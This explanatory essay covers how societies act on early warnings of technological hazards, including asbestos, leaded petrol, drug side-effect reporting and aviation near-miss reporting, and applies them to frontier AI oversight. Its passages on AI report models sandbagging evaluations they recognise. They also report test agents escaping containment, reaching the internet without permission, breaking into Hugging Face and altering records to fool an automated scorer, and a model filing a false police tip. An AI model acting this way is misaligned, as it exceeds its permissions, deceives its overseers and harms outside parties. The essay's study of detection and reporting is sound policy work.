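# Acting on early warnings about new technologies before harm is proven

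## Why acting on a warning is difficult

Governments and companies often hear that a new technology may be dangerous well before anyone can prove it, and they have to decide what to do in the meantime. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are one example. Manufacturers liked these gases for refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability would let CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Their argument rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation. Nobody had measured any ozone loss, and scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. By 1977, at least one company had already taken CFCs out of its aerosols, according to the European Environment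 Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a 2013 study of how societies respond to hazards they do not fully understand.

A *signal* is an observation that may indicate a hazard but does not prove one. In the early 1970s, James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic but saw no danger in them. An *early warning* is a signal that someone has interpreted as a possible danger and reported to a person or organization able to act. In 1974, Molina and Rowland interpreted the CFCs as a danger and called for a ban on further releases.

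Decisions about warnings can go wrong in two ways. A *missed warning*, or false negative, is one that proved right but that nobody acted on in time. Asbestos is the usual example. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, but builders kept installing asbestos for most of the following century. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a warning that led to action but proved wrong. In 1976, for example, the US government began vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The *response lag* is the time between a credible warning and the first measure that reduces the risk. It was at most three years for CFCs in spray cans and decades for asbestos.

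The European Environment Agency wrote in 2001 that regulators have to balance the harm of being too restrictive against the harm of being too permissive. The cost of a preventive measure is tangible, usually falls soon, and falls on people everyone can identify, whereas the harm from doing nothing tends to come later and affect people nobody can yet name. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a similar imbalance in innovation, where the benefits are concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and shared. These imbalances favour waiting, though not entirely, because the people harmed when a useful product never reaches the market can't be counted either.

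### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The European Environment Agency separates three conditions that people often call "uncertainty". Under *risk*, people know what harm can occur and roughly how likely it is. The agency's example is asbestos from 1930 onwards. Under *uncertainty*, they know what harm can occur but have no sound basis for estimating its probability. Farmers gave antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster, and from 1965 scientists had good reason to think that this would breed resistant bacteria that could affect people, but they could not say how likely that was. Under *ignorance*, nobody has thought of the harm. This was true of CFCs' effect on the ozone layer before 1974, and of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in the lining of the lungs, before 1959.

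The distinction between risk, uncertainty and ignorance matters because it determines whether a regulator can weigh a safety measure's cost against its expected benefit. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would remove a danger that has probability *p* of causing harm worth *H*. The measure is worth taking, on average, if *p* × *H* is larger than *C*. Under risk, a regulator can estimate all three values. Under uncertainty, *p* is unknown, and under ignorance, both *p* and *H* are unknown.

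Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, argues that it is unscientific for officials to assign a single probability when knowledge does not support one, however rigorous the calculation looks. Bayesian decision theorists, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, would answer that nobody can avoid having one. An official who compares the cost of a measure, *C*, with the cost of the harm it would prevent, *H*, and rejects the measure has in effect judged that the probability of harm, *p*, is smaller than *C* divided by *H*. Both points seem right. A rough guess at a probability can expose a decision's assumptions, but a regulator who reports it to two decimal places hides the fact that it is a guess, which is the main thing the public needs to know.

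The borders between the three states are also not sharp, and a substance can be in two of them at once for different kinds of harm. In its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency dated the known risk from asbestos to 1965 and the uncertainty about antibiotics to 1969, but it later dated them to 1930 and 1965. The asbestos dates probably differ partly because the 2001 entry covers lung cancer and mesothelioma along with other respiratory disease. By the agency's later dating, asbestos was a known hazard for nearly thirty years while its link to mesothelioma was still a matter of complete ignorance.

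*Prevention* is action against a hazard whose existence and likelihood are well established, such as keeping workers away from asbestos dust today. *Precaution* is action against a plausible hazard that is not yet established, and the precautionary principle is a family of rules about when to take it. The European Environment Agency considers the European Union's 1999 ban on some antibiotic growth promoters to be precaution, though late. Precaution is no longer possible once the harm is established. The agency argues that governments could have acted on smoking as a likely hazard in the 1950s and 1960s, but that by the 1990s the harm was certain and they could only prevent more of it.

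Regulators cannot ban a hazard nobody has thought of, but the agency suggests more modest precautions. They can check for properties that have been linked to harm before, such as how long a chemical lasts, whether it builds up in living tissue and how far it spreads. They can also fund long-term monitoring and avoid relying so heavily on one technology that there is no alternative if it proves harmful. CFCs would have done badly on this kind of screening, because even a chemist who knew nothing about ozone could see that the gases lasted a very long time and had to go somewhere.

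### Collingridge's dilemma

Warnings often come before proof, but acting on them early is difficult, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know that it has or will have them, and they have to be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

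Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Several generations later everybody could see the damage, but by then the car had become very hard to change. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, which happens when other technologies are built around the first one, so changing it means changing them as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also stresses a political obstacle, which is that people whose income depends on a widely used technology resist changes to it.

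Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is corrigible, in his sense, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling draw related strategies from his work, including keeping several technical options open and choosing systems whose performance suffers little from errors. For example, an industry made up of many small plants is easier to change than one that depends on a few enormous plants with specialised infrastructure.

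Collingridge admitted that flexibility of this kind usually costs more, and Croy bases his main objection on that. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew they would need monitoring. Judging whether corrigibility is worth the cost requires some ability to predict how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled prediction out. Croy adds that a less flexible route may be the reasonable one when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure.

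Collingridge's partial reply was that people can judge a system's flexibility by examining it, without forecasting what will happen to it. That is true, but it tells them only which option is more flexible, not how much the flexibility is worth. Croy's own answer is that knowledge is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Where foresight is poor, he would have developers pursue a spread of options, including some corrigible ones. A modest version of Collingridge's advice still holds, which is to choose the route that is easier to reverse when two routes cost about the same.

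New technologies have also proved easier to control since 1980 than the dilemma in its strongest form would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what burning fuel puts into the air. The article counts civil nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the worst case, among the successes because its operators are few and technically competent and engineers can build in many layers of backup. Control has gone less well where the causal mechanism was newly discovered, where the danger depended on how people behaved in response to an invention, and where the technology was a set of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. Artificial intelligence that can do almost any kind of desk work fits that last description closely.

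### The evidence dilemma and frontier AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *evidence dilemma* in the case of AI. According to the report, AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, and it makes no policy recommendations.

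The evidence dilemma overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns losing the power to change a technology, but it would arise even for a technology that stayed easy to change. It concerns what a decision-maker is entitled to do on thin evidence, a question on which AI researchers disagree sharply. Bengio and colleagues trace the evidence dilemma to gaps in the science and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders do not. They also list obstacles that better evidence would not remove. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a faulty system falls on people other than its maker.

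*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming or operating a computer. Evidence about the frontier comes from particular models, which developers replace within months. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025, so a legislator who reads their assessment a year later is reading about systems that are no longer at the frontier.

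METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tracks how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its original data showed this length doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. If a law took two years from first draft to force and the slower rate held throughout, models would by then handle tasks about eleven times as long as when drafting began. At the faster rate, the tasks would be about a hundred times as long.

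A rule can also become outdated when developers find a different way to improve a technology. Several governments used the amount of computing power that went into training an AI model to decide whether it needed extra scrutiny. Developers then found that they could get better results by letting a trained model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Bengio and colleagues note that a threshold based on training may not account for this.

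Measurements of what AI models can do are uncertain. METR has had to keep adding longer tasks because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Even after METR improved the test, the upper end of its range for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times its best estimate. These figures also measure capability rather than how often people are harmed, and evidence of harm takes longer to collect.

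### The steps from warning to action

For a warning to do any good, someone has to notice the signal (*detection*) and get it to a person with the power to respond (*delivery*). That person has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough (*judgement of the evidence*). The answer depends partly on the response they are considering, since a warning label needs less evidence than a ban. They then have to choose a measure that reduces the danger (*choice of measure*), and someone later has to check whether it still fits the facts (*review*).

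If a sound warning has a four-in-five chance of getting through each of the first four steps, it has only about a 41% chance of leading to a useful measure. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. In practice they affect one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. For example, people who expect their superiors to dismiss the evidence may never report it. Review lets an institution correct errors in either direction, by lifting a restriction that answered a false alarm or tightening one that was too weak. Without review, even a measure that would have been easy to reverse tends to stay in place.

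## How warning signals are detected and reported

Medicine and aviation have decades of experience in detecting dangers early and reporting them to someone who can act. Drug regulators receive plenty of reports and have to find the patterns in them, while aviation regulators need pilots to admit mistakes that nobody else saw. AI developers and governments face both problems, and AI systems may also behave differently when they are being tested.

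### Side effects of drugs

A trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that strikes one patient in fifty thousand, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients send one in when they suspect that a drug has done harm, and the regulator adds it to a database such as the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Nobody can find a pattern in such a database just by reading it. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, offered a simple statistic for the purpose. The *proportional reporting ratio* compares a reaction's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. It needs four counts:

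- *a*: reports that link the drug to the reaction
- *b*: reports that link the drug to any other reaction
- *c*: reports that link other drugs to the reaction
- *d*: reports that link other drugs to any other reaction

The formula is:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 100 of the 50,000 reports about all other drugs. Then *a* is 20, *b* is 980, *c* is 100 and *d* is 49,900. Liver failure appears in 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.2% of the reports about other drugs, so the ratio is 10.

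Evans and colleagues flagged a drug and a reaction for further attention if there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared is a statistic that measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in twenty. In the liver failure example, the value is about 130. Regulators and researchers still use these thresholds widely, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024).

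Most flags don't reveal a new side effect. When Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs, it produced 481 flags. Of these, 70% were known side effects, and 13% were probably symptoms of the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, or about 80 flags, needed investigation. An investigator first checks whether the drug's official product information already lists the reaction. If it doesn't, they read the individual reports to see when the symptoms began, what else the patient was taking and whether another illness could explain them.

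A high ratio cannot replace that reading, because it measures how often people report a reaction, whether or not the drug caused it. Patients on a heart drug have heart attacks partly because they have heart disease. A newspaper story about a drug can prompt doctors to report reactions they would otherwise have ignored. The ratio also can't show how likely a patient is to be harmed, because *a* + *b* is a number of reports and leaves out people who took the drug without trouble. The ratio can even be low when the danger is real. If doctors sent in another 9,000 reports of rashes from the new drug, liver failure would fall to 0.2% of its reports and the ratio would drop from 10 to 1, although the number of patients with liver failure would be the same.

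Most reactions never reach a database. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies, which estimated a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, the three reports needed for a flag represent about fifty patients with the reaction. If doctors failed to report the same share of every reaction to every drug, the missing share would cancel out of the ratio, but the flag would come later. In practice, doctors are less likely to report minor or expected reactions, and they may not realize that a drug caused the symptoms.

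Doctors often fail to report even serious drug reactions, for which Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 95%. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin dies and peels away, is hard to overlook. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* says that Canada had 674 episodes over six years and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them.

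### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that the United pilots told their company, which warned all its other pilots, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

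The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had good reason not to tell it about their mistakes. The FAA soon recognised this and asked NASA, the space and aeronautics research agency, to receive the reports instead, because NASA has no power to punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

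Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others who see something go wrong, or nearly go wrong, fill in a form with their name and contact details on a strip. A NASA analyst reads the report and can contact the sender with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. If the report points to a serious hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or another body that can fix it. Many of the other reports go into a public database that researchers and airlines can search.

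The stamped strip is valuable to the sender. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, from a controller for example. In that case it can record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the person

- sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it;
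- broke the rule by accident;
- has no other violation on record from the previous five years;
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and did not show a lack of competence.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which is probably more dependable than appealing to their public spirit. However, NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached.

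By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA credits the reports with contributing to several safety rules, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem is a poor guide to how often it occurs.

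Some airlines run their own reporting programmes. NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors, and that other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its data. Similar problems apply to most information about failures of AI models, because the developer holds the records and largely decides who sees them.

### Tests, incident counts and whistleblowers

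A *capability evaluation* is a test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Testers pick tasks that stand in for the danger, give the model tools and time, and score its attempts. They then compare the score with the level at which the developer has said it would add safeguards. Unlike drug reports, evaluations can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

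A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is harder to interpret than a high one. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have an ability the testers did not find a way to draw out. This is a particular problem for outside testers, because developers often give them less access than their own staff have. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests giving less weight to tests done with less access. An hour of testing with full access to a model's internals would count as one hour, and an hour through the ordinary public interface would count as 0.2 hours. Mehta calls these numbers placeholders, but some discount seems necessary.

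A model may also detect that it is being tested. Mehta cites 2024 experiments in which frontier models deliberately did badly on evaluations they recognized, a behaviour researchers call *sandbagging*. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their 2026 report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. As this happens more often, a reassuring test result becomes weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use. Drug testers do not have this problem, because a molecule acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it.

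Once people are using a model, researchers can count the things that go wrong. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026). This 55% rise does not show that AI became more harmful, or even that harm increased, because more people were using AI and journalists may have been paying more attention to it. To calculate an incident rate, researchers would need to know how much people used each system, and developers don't publish that consistently.

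The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which describes a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, identifies further weaknesses. Incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, so failures that nobody reports on, posts about or sues over are likely to go uncounted. Definitions of an incident also differ. Some require actual harm, others include near misses, and some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that worked as designed. A drug report at least names the drug, but investigators of AI incidents often cannot find out which system was involved or how someone had modified it. Without that information, nobody could calculate anything like the proportional reporting ratio for a particular model.

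Employees can fill some of these gaps, since they see test results and internal arguments that never reach the public. But they risk their jobs by speaking out, and they may have signed non-disclosure agreements. The meeting's recommendations include protecting staff who report a danger that has not yet caused harm, and voiding these agreements when companies use them to keep such reports from the authorities. A whistleblower may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, so someone with access to the company's records still has to check the report.

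### Two late detections in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI's investigation, published in August, found that the first warning signals had come weeks before the intrusion.

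Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that around the end of May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the test did not need to stop.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the later dates. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July, but wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July,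 12 days after the main attack began and 23 days after the June alert, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's monitoring had picked up signals in time, but nobody had recognized how serious they were. The company conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and it has since expanded its monitoring and paused some of its work on new models. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found that the agents had also altered records of their own actions so that an automated scorer would accept their answers as honest work.

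OpenAI's arrangements for the outside review show that a company can be more open about one part of an incident than another. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the observations in May, the June alert and the week OpenAI took to identify what was responsible. Outsiders could examine what the agents had done, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff had missed. To its credit, OpenAI included facts in that account that embarrass the company.

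Sabin adds that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Such incidents were probably more common than had been publicly reported.

A less serious case at Anthropic took longer to surface. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder, as Anderson reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The 81-day gap covers both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to report it. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay unacceptable, according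 to the Associated Press (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but not whose agents had done it. The Philadelphia police had little way of knowing that an AI model had sent one of the spam messages they received. Only the developers had the records that would have explained either event.

### Laws that require companies to report AI incidents

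Three laws oblige AI developers to report certain incidents to a government, though New York's RAISE Act will not apply until January 2027.

| | EU AI Act (Article 55) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
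| What | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incidents, mostly ones that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
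| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

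New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but all these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If the intrusion counted under California's law, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, but the law would not have made it find out sooner.

It is also unclear whether the intrusion would count. Nobody died or was injured. California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the intrusion meets those conditions. The EU's rules may also fit poorly. Mehta points out that they largely exclude systems a company never intends to market, and the main model in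 the intrusion was an internal research prototype. The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly fall outside all three laws.

So the laws mostly cover AI's equivalent of plane crashes and leave out near misses like the one before the TWA crash. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early signals, which is roughly how US aviation divides them. People who use a voluntary channel would need some protection. In the EU, the AI Office both receives incident reports and helps enforce the Act. The FAA gave up that arrangement for near misses in 1975. The EU's arrangement may not matter for a death, which a company would struggle to hide, but it could well discourage a company from reporting a failure that nobody else has noticed.

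Reporting also achieves little if the regulator can't understand the reports or has no power to act on them. According to The Future Society's account of the London meeting, regulators rarely have both the expertise and the authority.

### From finders to defenders

In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, proposed a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. It resembles the way security researchers handle software flaws. A *finder* discovers that a model can do something dangerous and reports it in confidence to a *coordinator*. The coordinator judges how serious the discovery is and alerts the *defenders*, who can reduce the danger. For example, if a company's testers found that a new model could break into a common type of hospital software, the coordinator could warn the software's maker and the hospitals before criminals had the same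 ability.

Mehta has worked out a version for models that companies use internally. Finders, including company staff, independent researchers and government testers, would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was evading control. Separate groups of defenders would deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree on its first steps in advance, so that nobody had to decide during an emergency who was responsible. The groups would be independent of the company that sent the report.

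The United States had no such coordinator when Mehta's paper appeared in 2026. Mehta proposes that the Commerce Department's export control bureau could receive the reports and the government's AI testing centre could assess them. Neither had the authority to make companies report or to enforce anything, so Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot.

A coordinator might have shortened the confusion in July 2026 by comparing what Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that unidentified AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI had records of its own agents misbehaving. The weekly AI risks council that a former head of the US cybersecurity agency proposed in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) would have a similar purpose. But a coordinator or council would have needed OpenAI to report its June alert, and the staff who handled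 it had not thought it serious enough to stop the test.

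## Why warnings fail to produce decisions

OpenAI's June alert reached people who could have stopped the test, but they let it continue. Many warnings about older technologies also reached their recipients without leading to action. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons* project collected 34 histories of hazards in two volumes, published in 2001 and 2013, partly to find out why.

### The Late Lessons case studies

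For the first volume, the European Environment Agency asked each case's author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it and when, what costs and benefits resulted from their action or inaction, and what later decision-makers can learn. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* says the costs and benefits were the hardest to establish, partly because most authors were technical specialists rather than economists. For the second volume, the agency gave authors seven questions and had other experts review the chapters.

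Only five of the 34 cases describe precautionary action: Europe's ban on hormones in cattle feed, its restrictions on genetically modified crops, its ban on some antibiotics as growth promoters, and two French bans, on a toxic boat paint and on a pesticide suspected of harming bees. The collection is a better guide to how warnings fail than to how often institutions ignore them, because the agency mostly chose cases in which a warning had proved right, though the 2013 volume also includes a study of 88 alleged false alarms. The agency also chose authors who had been closely involved in their subjects, so they knew the evidence well but were not neutral. David Gee, who co-wrote the chapters on asbestos and leaded petrol, had been a trade union safety adviser, and his co-author on petrol, Herbert Needleman, had fought the lead industry for years.

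The European Environment Agency names seven barriers to acting on a warning:

- opposition from powerful companies and the scientists and politicians who support them
- misunderstandings about what the precautionary principle means
- the difficulty of understanding complex living systems, in which one illness can have many causes
- the gap between the evidence scientists want before they accept a cause and the weaker evidence that may justify a public measure
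- poor analysis of costs and benefits, and market prices that leave out the harm a product does
- short-term thinking in politics and finance
- failure to involve the public, who could have counterbalanced the companies

Governments also mishandle warnings internally. When BSE, or "mad cow disease", appeared in British cattle in the 1980s, the agriculture ministry took about 17 months to tell the health department. In 1988, expert advisers thought there might be a scientific case for keeping all cattle brains out of human food, but they considered a ban politically impossible. Ministers needed those two judgements separately, because it was their job to judge what was politically feasible.

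Regulators did act quickly on some warnings. For the hormone drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP, four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or of low sperm counts were enough. A cluster of rare illnesses makes the cause easier to identify. The harm from asbestos and lead was harder to trace because it mostly developed slowly and much of it resembled harm from other causes.

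### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, wrote in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians and officials. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, found that officials ignored these reports even though nobody had refuted them.

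In 1899, a London doctor named Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that he had only the man's word for it and that factories now took more care to control dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

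Britain's Factory Department considered further action on asbestos in 1912 and 1917 and decided both times that it had too little evidence. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada had found the evidence strong enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

In 1930, two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, published the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them, and in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the job. That 66% was probably too low, because they examined only people who were still well enough to work. In 1931, 33 years after the first warning, the government introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they didn't protect the people who installed asbestos, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions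 under them by 1968.

Meanwhile doctors had begun to find cancer. Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, ran three investigations and found no sign of it, but the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the company turned to an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, who found that workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. He published this in 1955 although the directors tried to stop him. In 1960, researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, 45 of them in people who had earlier been in contact with asbestos. Some had only played on waste heaps as children. Britain's 1969 rules set a dust limit that took no account of either cancer, and a complete ban did not take effect until 1999.

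Asbestos diseases take roughly 10 to 40 years to appear after exposure, which made it easy to argue for waiting. A factory owner who cut the dust in 1930 could truthfully say that the workers falling ill in 1950 had breathed the old air. By the time anyone could show that the new air was dangerous too, the owner had cut the dust again and could repeat the argument. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray used the argument in 1906, and researchers were still using it at a conference in 1964. *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (Times Higher Education, 2001), a review of a history of the industry, describes companies periodically declaring that the hazard was over.

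Around 2000, asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965, soon after most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993, they would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected by 2030 and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, but even half as many victims spared would be 17,000 people. Asbestos also saved lives by stopping fires, and in 1967 the *Lancet* called it "ludicrous" to outlaw the material in all circumstances. But by the 1970s most uses had substitutes, and some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool since the 1940s.

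### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted an additive to stop engines from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too soon. Its chemist Thomas Midgley chose tetraethyl lead. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, asked GM whether it had considered this. According to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data.

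In October 1924, five workers who made the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and another 35 had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that indicated no risk to the public. GM had paid for the experiments, and the bureau had agreed to send its drafts to the additive's maker, the Ethyl Corporation, for "comments, criticism and approval".

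The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 24 May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Several doctors argued that the industry should have to prove the additive safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. His speech shifted the burden of proof back to the health scientists, who could point to dead factory workers but did not yet have evidence of harm to the public.

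The meeting lasted less than seven hours, and participants hardly discussed alternatives. In 1921 Midgley had used petrol blended with 30% alcohol to drive to an engineers' meeting, and had praised alcohol's "tremendous advantages", though he thought it would be expensive. By 1925 he and his superior at GM were telling the public that no alternative existed.

A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause disease and urged the Public Health Service to continue the research with public money. The service never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and GM conducted and funded all the studies of the additive.

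### Control of research and manufactured doubt

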